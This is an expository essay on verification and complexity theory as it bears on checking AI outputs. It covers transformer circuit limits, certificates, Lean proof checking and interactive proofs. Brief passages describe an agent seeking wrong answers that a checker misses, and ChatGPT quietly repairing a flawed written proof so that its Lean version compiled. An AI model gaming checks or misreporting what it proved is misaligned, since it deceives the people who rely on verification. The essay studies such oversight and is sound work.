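Chen and colleagues proved a bound with explicit numbers for decoders with L layers and prompts of n tokens. It applies when Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where Hdp is heads × dimension × bits. In Llama 3.1 8B, Hdp is 32 × 128 × 16 = 65,536, or 2¹⁶. For a single layer of that width, the exponent is 1/16, so the bound applies when 2¹⁶ ≤ n^(1/16). This requires a prompt of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, while a window of 256,000 tokens holds about 2¹⁸.

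| Network | Layers | Heads × dimension × bits | Bound applies from (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer as wide as those of Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 65,536 | 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ |
| Two such layers | 2 | 65,536 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10^1,233 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 57,344 | 10^(10^34.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 65,536 | 10^(10^39.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 81,920 | 10^(10^77.8) |

Kurtulush calculated the thresholds for the two Qwen models, and the same formula gives the others. The detailed construction in the proof needs slightly longer prompts, about 2²⁶⁸ tokens for the single layer. For the bound to apply within a real window of 256,000 tokens, the product could be no larger than 2, as in a layer with one head that passes on a single two-bit number.

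Failure is certain at these threshold lengths, but a network may start to fail at much shorter ones. The one-layer bound of Peng and colleagues, about mothers and professions, shows how large the difference can be. It guarantees errors from about 5,300 names for a layer with 32 heads, 128 entries per head and 16 bits per entry. The bound of Chen and colleagues also concerns chained lookups, but the method they needed for deeper networks gives a much weaker result for one layer. Nobody has proved an equally sharp bound for 28 layers, so how long a prompt such a network can handle remains an open question.

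The TC0 limit gives no threshold input length beyond which a particular model must fail. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their negative results are asymptotic and that transformers may solve the problems easily on short inputs. They suggest extending the analysis to small n as future work.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Even a theorem with the right numbers may concern only the hardest inputs of a given length. The inputs that people actually have can be much easier, as programs called SAT solvers show. Satisfiability is NP-complete, but chip makers routinely use solvers on formulas with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables, and often get an answer within minutes or hours. Many of these formulas are used to check chips. An engineer writes a formula that can be satisfied if some input makes the chip break a rule, and the chip passes if the solver proves that nothing satisfies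 the formula.

Most modern solvers learn from failed attempts. Take the formula (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not a or not c). The solver tries setting a to true. The second bracket requires c to be true and the third requires it to be false, so the solver records that a must be false and never tries setting it to true again. The first bracket now requires b to be true. In a large formula, one recorded condition can eliminate a vast number of combinations. Formulas from engineering seem to suit this method because each part of a chip connects to only a few others, though researchers don't fully understand why it works so well.

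The same solvers can fail on much smaller formulas. For example, the claim that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes, one to a hole, takes 420 variables to write out. The claim is obviously false, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of refutation these solvers essentially produce grows exponentially with the number of holes.

Worst-case results matter more when someone chooses the inputs to cause trouble. No one chooses a dispatcher's maps to defeat her checker, but an agent that gains from having its work accepted might search for wrong answers that the checker misses. The checker's accuracy on typical answers is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the agent's answers. Cryptography depends on problems believed to be hard on randomly chosen inputs, which is a stronger requirement than having some hard cases.

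A checker can also be useful if it verifies only an approximate claim. Suppose the dispatcher's forty-stop route is 290 kilometres long and she wants to know how much longer it is than the shortest route. If distances are the same in both directions, the checker can find the shortest set of links that connects all the stops. It goes through the 780 pairs of stops from shortest distance to longest and keeps each link that joins two groups not yet connected. Any complete route also connects all the stops, so it can't be shorter than the total length of these links. If they add up to 250 kilometres, the dispatcher's route is at most 16% longer than the shortest.

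Approximation has limits too. Even when distances are symmetric and a detour is never shorter than the direct route, finding a travelling salesperson tour guaranteed to be within about 0.8% of the shortest is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Merrill and Sabharwal note that such results often extend limits on exact solutions to approximate ones.

### Do harder problems take models more tokens?

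If worst-case complexity were a good guide to which problems are hard for language models, the models should write more on problems in harder classes. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on twelve standard problems, from sorting to the NP-complete subset sum problem, where the task is to find numbers in a list that add up to a target. The lists had between 10 and 100 items, with 32 examples of each length. Five open-weight models released in 2025, which anyone can download, worked through the problems step by step without tools (two Nemotron models, two gpt-oss models and one Qwen3 model).

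Wu and colleagues ranked the problems by the average number of tokens the models wrote and by worst-case running time. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were the same, and 0 that they were unrelated. For the five models, the correlations ranged from 0.008 to 0.213. Some of the averages were:

| Problem | Worst-case time | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Find four numbers that add up to a target | n³ | 1,968 |
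| Find any subset that adds up to a target | 2ⁿ | 3,508 |
| Sort a list | n log n | 5,466 |
| Find the four numbers whose sum is closest to a target | n³ | 10,926 |
| Choose the most valuable items within a weight limit | n × limit | 12,421 |

Sorting took about 56% more tokens than subset sum. These averages include wrong answers, so they measure how much the models wrote, which may differ from how much they needed to write. But for the larger Nemotron model and lists of 80 items, sorting also needed more tokens than subset sum to reach 50% accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting takes more tokens because the model has to write out a long list and any mistake can make the answer wrong, while subset sum often allows shortcuts.

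The subset sum examples were probably easy by classical standards as well. In the sample prompt, all the numbers are below 100. If that was also true of the longest lists, which have 100 items, no total could exceed 10,000. A list of 100 items has about 10³⁰ subsets, so on average about 10²⁶ subsets would share each total. An ordinary program can solve such a problem in about a million steps by recording which totals are reachable after each item. The exponential worst case requires much larger numbers. The low correlations therefore count against using a problem's worst-case class to predict token use, but they don't contradict complexity theory. They are also imprecise because they are based on only twelve problems. A measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.4 to 0.7.

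Two problems in the table, both about choosing four numbers, illustrate the difference between meeting a condition and finding the best answer. They have the same worst-case time. In one, any four numbers that summed to the target would do, so the models could stop at the first success. They wrote more than five times as much in the other, where they had to find the sum closest to the target and no exact match existed.

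Wu and colleagues also propose a measure of difficulty. They cut off each model's reasoning at budgets from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, ask for an answer each time, and plot accuracy against the logarithm of the budget. The difficulty is the share of the graph above this curve. The difficulty rankings agree well between models, with an average correlation of 0.83. They correlate more strongly with the length of the correct answer (0.60) than with worst-case time (0.28).

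All these figures are for solving problems, and the order would probably be different for checking. To check a sorted list, a model compares neighbouring numbers and makes sure none has been lost or added. To check a subset, it confirms the numbers come from the list and adds them up. But confirming that four numbers give the closest possible sum still requires ruling out every other choice.

### A proof about learning human-like AI

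A dispute about machine learning depends on the same difference between arbitrary inputs and actual ones. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that creating systems with human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable. If that were right, suitable weights might exist, but no practical training procedure would find them.

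Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out an argument by van Rooij and colleagues and explains why he thinks it fails. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. She must find a program, within a given length limit, that chooses an acceptable behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. The required advantage may be as small as 1/nᵈ for some constant d, where n is the size of the situation's description. According to the theorem, no efficient method can do this.

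The proof uses a problem that is intractable under standard assumptions. Someone can draw n-bit strings labelled 0 or 1, is promised that one of two cases holds, and must decide which. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. If the engineer had an efficient learning method that worked for every distribution, she could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would show that the labels are predictable. The method would therefore solve the problem efficiently, so under the same assumptions no such method exists.

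Guerzhoy objects that the distribution D changes meaning between the informal argument and the proof. D describes human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including one whose labels come from a cryptographic function. The proof therefore rules out a method that learns every such distribution, but not one that learns human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. For example, people's chess moves mostly follow the rules of chess.

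Guerzhoy shows that the proof must be flawed by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels of the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The same proof would then show that no method can learn to label those photographs, yet neural networks have learned to do so. It would even show that no method can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. That formula might have only two variables in each bracket, and a fast algorithm can solve formulas of that kind.

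The theorem may be correct for arbitrary distributions. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), van Rooij presented it in a talk with the condition that no additional assumptions are made about the class of models. Practical learning methods make such assumptions. Convolutional networks, for instance, apply the same small filter across the whole image, which suits photographs.

Someone might try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out algorithms whose outputs are very hard to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this. If the training data include their written steps, learning may become much easier. He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable. A proof about the actual distribution of human behaviour would first need a mathematical definition of that distribution.

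### People and ordinary computers have limits too

One objection to arguments from fixed size is that they apply to every checker, including computers and people. A laptop with a one-terabyte disk can store about 8 × 10¹² bits, so by the counting argument there is a check on 43-bit inputs that no program stored on it could perform. If a human brain has 10¹⁵ synapses and each stores five bits, there is a check on 53-bit inputs that no brain could perform. Nobody can judge all sentences of 610 characters in Stockmeyer and Meyer's language or compare 6 × 10¹⁶ routes one by one. People still audit accounts and review programs. If such limits made a checker unreliable for ordinary work, every checker would be unreliable.

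Cognitive scientists already apply complexity theory to people. *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing* (van Rooij, 2015) describes intractability as a long-standing difficulty in the field. Intractability can also be useful, because a theory must be wrong somewhere if it implies that people solve an intractable problem exactly in every case. Perhaps people settle for approximate answers, or meet only easier cases. Either explanation could also apply to a neural network.

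A person who works through a formal check has limited time and memory, whether or not a computer could simulate that person. The reply that people aren't computers therefore does little to support the argument from fixed size. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) hold that humans are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can produce will capture. They reject the principle, often used against them, that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Even if they are right, they are mainly concerned with open-ended environments, while the theorems about checking concern tasks with formal definitions.

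A better reply relies on a limit specific to the architecture instead of the general limits. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the TC0 limit to what they call the parallelism tradeoff. Processing all positions at once makes transformers efficient to train at huge scale, but it also makes each pass shallow. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits. An ordinary processor can repeat a step as many times as the input requires, and so can a person who follows object A through a list of swaps with a finger. A network that must answer in one pass can't, so if TC0 differs from NC1, it fails on some lists that the person and the processor would get right. The reply doesn't apply to a model with a chain of thought, which can repeat steps within its context window much as a person does with pencil and paper.

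## Checking an answer that comes with a certificate

The TC0 limit is a problem for a one-pass checker that receives only a question and an answer. The prover, the system that supplies the answer, can also send a certificate, which is extra material that makes the answer easier to check. The checker doesn't have to trust the prover. It needs soundness (no certificate can make it accept a wrong answer) and completeness (every right answer has a certificate it accepts).

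### A listed path

If TC0 differs from L, no fixed neural network can decide in one pass, for every map of two-way links, whether two points are connected. Suppose instead that a prover claims junctions A and F are connected and lists the path A, C, D, F. The checker confirms that the list starts at A and ends at F, then looks for the links A–C, C–D and D–F on the map. None of these look-ups depends on the result of another, so the checker can do all three at once. A path with a thousand links needs a thousand look-ups, but the checker can still do them all in one round.

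A circuit can do this check by comparing each step of the path with every link on the map. An OR gate for each step outputs 1 if any link matches, and a final AND gate outputs 1 if every step has a match. The circuit has constant depth and does no counting, so the check is in AC0.

Finding a path is harder to do in parallel than checking one, because a search has to find the junctions in between, which the certificate already lists. The same is true of the five swaps. If the prover lists A's place after each swap as 2, 2, 4, 4, 3, the checker can test all five entries at once, each against the entry before it and one swap. If TC0 differs from NC1, a network can therefore check a record of A's places in one pass even when the list of swaps is too long for it to work out those places in one pass.

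The claim that no path exists from A to F also has a short certificate. The prover lists a group of junctions that includes A but not F, and the checker confirms that no link leads out of the group, which again takes one small test per link. Any path from A to F would have to leave the group, so no such path exists.

### A record of any computation

In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently found a way to break any computation into small local conditions, which they used to show that problems such as satisfiability are NP-complete. The computation can be written as a table in which each row shows a Turing machine's whole tape after one more step, with the machine's state marked at the cell where the head is. The head moves at most one cell per step, so each cell's content depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. A checker can test all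 the cells at once against a short list of permitted combinations. It also confirms that the first row contains the right input and that the last row shows the machine accepting.

*Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* (Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues, 2013) starts from a consequence of this idea. If an algorithm can check a system's proofs in polynomial time, another system can simulate that one with proofs that AC0 circuits can check. The new proof is essentially a record of the old checker reading and accepting the old proof, and an algorithm can produce this record in polynomial time. So every "yes" answer to an NP problem has a certificate that a constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can check, a fact that Beyersdorff and colleagues describe as folklore. Constant-depth circuits can even check such records for every problem that some algorithm can decide, although the records and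 the circuits may then have to be enormous.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for evaluating threshold circuits also covers AC0 circuits, so a network with a fixed number of layers and suitable weights can check these records in one pass. The TC0 limit restricts what such a network can compute on its own, but doesn't stop it from checking an NP answer that comes with a full record of the working.

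Reformatting makes the proofs longer. If an ordinary program takes a million steps to check a certificate of 1,000 tokens, the full table can have about a million rows and a million columns, or 10¹² cells. A log of changes, like the one a model writes when it imitates a Turing machine, is much shorter. To make the log checkable, each entry must also give the head's position and the symbol the machine read. The checker must confirm that each symbol read matches the latest earlier entry for that cell, which it can do in constant depth by comparing all pairs of entries. But even at one token each, a million entries fill about four context windows of 256,000 tokens.

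Beyersdorff and colleagues then ask whether an even weaker kind of circuit could check proofs. NC0 circuits have constant depth, and their gates take at most two inputs each. An output of an NC0 circuit of depth 3 can depend on only eight input bits, so a single accept-or-reject output could never take a whole proof into account. They therefore use a different arrangement, in which the circuit reads a proof and outputs the statement that it proves. The circuit must never output a false statement, and it must be able to output every true one. For paths, the circuit reads a map and a list of junctions and outputs the map, adding any link that the listed path needs. The map it outputs therefore always contains a path. (Their version of this requires a map arranged in layers of fixed width.)

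This works for some hard problems, including a P-complete problem about evaluating circuits and an NP-complete version of satisfiability, but fails for some very easy ones, such as the claim that exactly one bit in a string is 1. With a circuit of depth 3, the bit in position 5 depends on at most eight bits of the proof. Some setting of those eight bits must put a 1 there, and the rest of the output must then be 0, whatever the other proof bits are. So at least one in 2⁸ = 256 possible proofs produces the string whose only 1 is in position 5. The same is true of every other position, and each proof produces only one string, so the strings can have at most 256 bits. This maximum increases with depth but is finite for any fixed depth.

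Beyersdorff and colleagues also show that NC0 circuits can't check majority, even with a certificate. These failures don't carry over to transformers, because an attention step can draw on every position in the text. An AC0 circuit can check that exactly one bit is 1 without a certificate, by confirming that at least one bit is 1 and that no two bits are both 1.

### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

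Sometimes an answer is easy to check without a certificate. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published the randomised test for matrix products that is a counterexample to Sikka and Sikka's claim about verification. To test whether C is the product of A and B, the checker picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two results always match.

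Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover claims that the last entry is 51. There are four possible vectors:

| r | B × r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
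| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

The test misses this error half the time, and it misses no error more often than that, whatever the size of the matrix. If column j of C is wrong, we can pair up the vectors that differ only in entry j. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 adds column j of the true product to one side of the comparison and column j of C to the other. These columns differ, so the two sides can't agree for both vectors in a pair. At least half of all vectors therefore reveal the error. After 20 independent trials, the chance of missing it is at most about one in a million.

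Each trial takes 3n² multiplications. For 2-by-2 matrices, that is 12, more than the eight needed to compute the product. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, 20 trials take 60 million multiplications, while the schoolbook method takes a billion.

The saving could also matter to a model that writes out its work. Three 100-by-100 matrices take at least 30,000 tokens. At one token per multiplication, the schoolbook method would need another million, far more than a 256,000-token window can hold. Seven trials of Freivalds' test would fit, and they would have less than a 1% chance of missing an error if the model made no mistakes of its own.

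The prover must not know the random vectors in advance. If it knew that the checker would use only (1, 0), it could put any error in the second column without being detected.

### Claims that nothing better exists

As far as anyone knows, many claims of absence or optimality have no short certificates. For example, deciding whether a formula is false under every setting of its variables is coNP-complete. If every true claim of this kind had a polynomial-length certificate that a checker could verify in polynomial time, this problem and every other problem in coNP would be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Most researchers think that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, because if P equalled NP, NP would equal coNP.

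The same obstacle applies to shortest tours. Suppose a map has n junctions, and the distance between two junctions is 1 if a link joins them and 2 if not. A tour then has length n exactly when it uses only links. If shortest tours always had short certificates, a prover could show that no tour uses only links by sending a shortest tour with its certificate, and the checker could confirm that its length is more than n. The claim that no such tour exists is also coNP-complete, so NP would equal coNP.

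This rules out any scheme that gives every map a short certificate, unless NP equals coNP. Many maps could still have short certificates, and methods in which the checker questions the prover over several rounds could still work.

A certificate that something doesn't exist can be extremely long. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue gives the same colour to some three numbers that satisfy a² + b² = c². The solver's proof took up about 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

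### How large routes get certified

To certify a shortest tour, the prover has to show that every tour is at least that long. One way is to give each city a number, chosen so that the numbers of any two cities add up to no more than the distance between them. Here is an example with four cities, whose numbers are A = 1, B = 2, C = 3 and D = 4:

| Pair | Sum of the numbers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
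| A–B | 3 | 3 |
| B–C | 5 | 5 |
| C–D | 7 | 7 |
| D–A | 5 | 5 |
| A–C | 4 | 6 |
| B–D | 6 | 8 |

Every leg of a tour is at least as long as the sum of the numbers at its two ends. Each city is at the end of two legs, so any tour is at least 2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 20 long. The tour A, B, C, D and back to A has length 3 + 5 + 7 + 5 = 20, so no tour is shorter. The checker has tested six pairs of cities without examining any other tour. For the dispatcher's forty stops, it would test 780 pairs.

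On most maps, no choice of numbers gives a bound equal to the length of the shortest tour. The prover can raise the bound by also giving numbers to groups of cities, since a tour has to enter and leave every group, and by using more complicated conditions of the same kind. If a gap remains, the prover splits the tours into those that use a particular link and those that don't, and certifies each case separately. In the worst case, the number of cases grows exponentially, which is how the coNP obstacle appears in practice.

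For many real maps, the number of cases stays manageable. In 2006, David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues used their program Concorde to find a shortest tour of 85,900 points from a chip design, which has more than 10^386,000 possible tours. The computation took about 136 years of processor time, and the team later published a program and data that anyone can use to check that the tour is optimal. In 2025, Cook and others found a shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Programs like Concorde usually solve a map with forty stops in about a second, so the dispatcher could reasonably ask for a certified route.

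### Proof assistants

Each certificate described so far suits one kind of claim. A proof assistant such as Lean can check certificates for almost any precise mathematical claim. The claim and its proof are written in Lean's formal language, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from a fixed set of rules. The proof can come from an unreliable source, because the kernel rejects it if any step is wrong.

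The kernel could have a bug, so several people have written independent checkers for Lean proofs. According to Lean's website, a public benchmark of such checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena, has launched.

Wired's article on Sikka and Sikka's paper described this approach as one response to their argument. It featured Harmonic, whose AI system Aristotle writes its output in Lean so that Lean's kernel can check it. The kernel, an ordinary program that can run for as long as the proof requires, replaces Sikka and Sikka's second agent. The language model may still fail to find a proof, leaving the user without a verified answer, but a correct kernel won't accept a false theorem.

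Harmonic's reply works only for claims with a formal statement, so it can help with software but not with a history essay. In 2009, a team in Australia used another proof assistant, Isabelle, to complete a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for about 8,700 lines of C code. Checking such a proof is routine for a computer, but writing it took the team years.

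### What the kernel doesn't check

A file that passes Lean's check can still prove less than its reader thinks. Lean's keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and authors can add their own axioms. In *Updates*, a blog post about AI-written Lean proofs, gasstationmanager (2026) warns that newcomers may not know the pitfalls of trusting a proof because it compiles. The post recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and checking the proofs against them with the tools SafeVerify and Comparator, so that people can read the statements without having to read the proofs.

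Someone still has to decide whether each statement means what it should. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose a delivery program's specification requires a van's capacity minus its load to be at least zero, with both written as natural numbers. Every load meets this requirement, so the program could overload the van even with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

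A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked ChatGPT to translate it into Lean. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors, and it compiled. The check confirmed the claim but gave no support to the written proof. When the only test is whether the Lean version compiles, a system can pass by repairing or replacing the written proof.

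Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and published a paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives of order m using derivatives up to order m + 4 of another function. The closest Lean version needs derivatives of order m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Another estimate has a different bound in Lean, reached by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean check can't show that the paper's proof is right, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

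According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If the proofs differ, someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can still rely on the Lean proof, provided the formal statement is right. But a mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's intermediate results may be relying on something Lean never checked.

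OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has a smaller mismatch. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, though one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. According to Enter.co, OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October and the company verified it in Lean the next day. The three complexity theorists who agreed to lead an outside review wrote that their involvement should not be taken as certification.

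### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has released mathematical results both with and without certificates. In August 2026, it published ten results in a 249-page document, each with a formal proof that a machine can recheck, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

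OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims. A kernel would have rejected a proof containing the faulty step. But an AI translator might have repaired the step without telling anyone, as ChatGPT did with the polynomial, and the error would have stayed in the written manuscript.

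The remaining manuscripts need human readers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about those without a Lean version. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

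Even if every result had a Lean proof, mathematicians would still have work to do. Lean can confirm that a result follows logically, but Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that this doesn't show whether the result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

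## Checking by questioning a more capable system

A prover that claims no shorter tour exists may have no short certificate to send, but it might still convince a checker by answering questions. In an interactive proof, the checker's questions depend on random numbers, and the prover must answer each one before it sees the next. The checker runs in polynomial time, while the prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. By the usual definition, an honest prover must get a true claim accepted with probability at least 2/3, and no prover may get a false claim accepted with probability above 1/3. Repeating the exchange with fresh random numbers and taking the majority verdict can make both error probabilities arbitrarily small.

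Without randomness, the questioning would add nothing, because a prover that could predict every question could write down all its answers in advance as an ordinary certificate.

### Sum-check with two variables

Many of the strongest results use a protocol called sum-check, which grew out of work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan around 1990. The prover uses it to show the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. For example, x + y − xy equals 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false. Its values at the four settings are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so their sum, 3, is the number of settings that make the formula true. Likewise, a longer formula can be turned into a polynomial whose sum is zero exactly when no setting makes the formula true.

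In this example, the checker keeps only remainders after division by 11, so −14 counts as 8. (The prime has to be larger than the number of settings, or eleven solutions would look like none.) An honest prover claims the correct total of 3, and a dishonest one claims 4:

| Step | True claim: 3 | False claim: 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover adds up over y and sends a polynomial in x | x + 1 | 2x + 1 |
| Checker adds its values at x = 0 and x = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
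| Checker picks x = 4 at random and works out the value there | 5 | 9 |
| Prover sends a polynomial in y for x = 4 | 4 − 3y | 4 + y |
| Checker adds its values at y = 0 and y = 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Checker picks y = 6 at random and works out the value there | 8 | 10 |
| Checker computes x + y − xy itself at x = 4, y = 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

The dishonest prover can't send x + 1, because its values add up to 3, so it has to send a different line. Two different lines agree at one point at most, and 2x + 1 agrees with x + 1 only at x = 0. If the checker happens to pick 0, the prover can answer truthfully from then on, and the checker will accept the false claim. Otherwise the prover has to defend a second false claim, about y, and again has one chance in 11. The checker therefore accepts the original false claim with probability 1/11 + (10/11 × 1/11) = 21/121, or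 about 17%, and no prover can do better. The claim passes five independent runs about once in 6,000 attempts.

A larger prime also reduces the risk. With v variables, exponents of at most d and a prime p, the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most vd/p. For 40 variables, exponents up to 3 and a prime near 10¹⁸, this is about 10⁻¹⁶. The checker sends only 40 random numbers, while computing the sum directly would require adding over a trillion terms.

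As in Freivalds' test, the prover must not know the random numbers in advance. If it knew that the checker would pick x = 4, it could send 4x. The values of 4x at 0 and 1 add up to 4, as the false claim requires, and its value at 4 is 16, which counts as 5, the true value. The prover could then answer everything else honestly, and the checker would accept the false claim.

### IP = PSPACE

The class PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes NP and coNP. Adi Shamir extended sum-check to prove that the problems with interactive proofs, a class called IP, are exactly those in PSPACE. Showing that every problem in IP is also in PSPACE is straightforward, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation, one at a time, and work out the best chance any prover has of convincing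 the checker.

The dispatcher's checker could therefore confirm in polynomial time that no tour is shorter, even if NP and coNP differ. But as Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) point out in *Delegating Computation*, the honest prover in these early protocols needs more than polynomial time even for problems that an ordinary program solves quickly.

### Computations of bounded depth

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's own protocol, which they first published in 2008, is much cheaper for the prover. Suppose a circuit with S gates and depth d computes an answer from an input of length n. The two sides then have these costs:

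| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Prover's time | Polynomial in S |
| Checker's time | n × a polynomial in d and log S |
| Length of all messages | d × a power of log S |

The checker always accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2 in one run. This bound holds no matter how powerful a dishonest prover is. The circuit must be regular enough for a program with O(log S) bits of memory to print it, so that the checker never has to read the whole circuit. If the circuit's depth is at most a power of log n, the checker's running time is nearly linear in the length of the input.

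*Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024) explains the protocol by first describing two simpler ones that fail. In the first, the checker asks for the inputs of the final gate, then for the inputs of the gates that produced them, and so on, so the number of questions doubles with each layer. In the second, the checker follows only one randomly chosen input of each gate. Its chance of catching a prover that lies about a single gate near the bottom is then only 1/2ᵈ for d layers, or about one in a million for twenty layers.

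Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by having the prover encode each layer as a polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points, so a false value for one gate changes the encoding almost everywhere, and checking a random point will probably reveal it. Sum-check turns a claim about one point in a layer's encoding into claims about two points in the layer below. To keep the number of claims from doubling at each layer, the prover describes the polynomial along the line through those two points, and the checker picks one random point on the line. After the last layer, only a claim about the input remains, which the checker can test without the prover.

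For forty cities, the Held–Karp method takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps in about forty stages, so its circuit is huge but fairly shallow, and it is also very regular. The theorem shows that a checker can confirm the length of the shortest tour in time polynomial in the number of cities, although the prover's work is exponential. On most maps, a certificate from a program such as Concorde would require far less computation from both the prover and the checker.

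The theorem saves the checker little work when each step of a computation depends on the one before, because the depth is close to the total running time. The survey *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* points out that if the honest prover can solve a problem in polynomial time, a polynomial-time checker could also solve it alone, but a checker limited to almost linear time can still benefit from the prover's help.

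A transformer's forward pass is a shallow circuit, so a small device could in principle use this kind of protocol to confirm that a large model computed its output correctly from given weights, but not that the output is true.

### Checkers of constant depth

The checker in an interactive proof can be as shallow as a single forward pass, or even shallower. In *Verifying and decoding in constant depth* (2007), Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues proved that NC0 checkers, whose gates take at most two inputs each, are enough for every problem in PSPACE. The limit applies to the checker's depth in each round. As Goldwasser and colleagues note in their later paper, the checker may still use polynomially many processors and exchange polynomially long messages. Rothblum's 2009 doctoral thesis, *Delegating computation reliably*, describes a general transformation that makes the checker's depth constant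 in interactive proofs.

It is easier to see why this works for AC0 checkers, whose gates can take any number of inputs. During sum-check, the checker only has to send random numbers and can leave all its arithmetic until the end. By then it has nothing left to hide from the prover, so the prover can also write out the checker's calculation as a table. The checker tests every cell of the table in parallel, as it would with a certificate.

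A transformer with a fixed number of layers and suitable weights can do this final test in one pass, so the TC0 limit doesn't prevent it from checking claims in PSPACE if it has a source of random numbers, a prover to question and room for a polynomially long transcript. Questioning makes a large difference, since Beyersdorff and colleagues showed that NC0 circuits that receive a single written proof can't verify even majority. An NC0 checker still has some fixed chance of accepting a false claim, because its verdict depends on only a few bits. A network can reduce this chance by combining verdicts from many runs.

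### Debate between two provers

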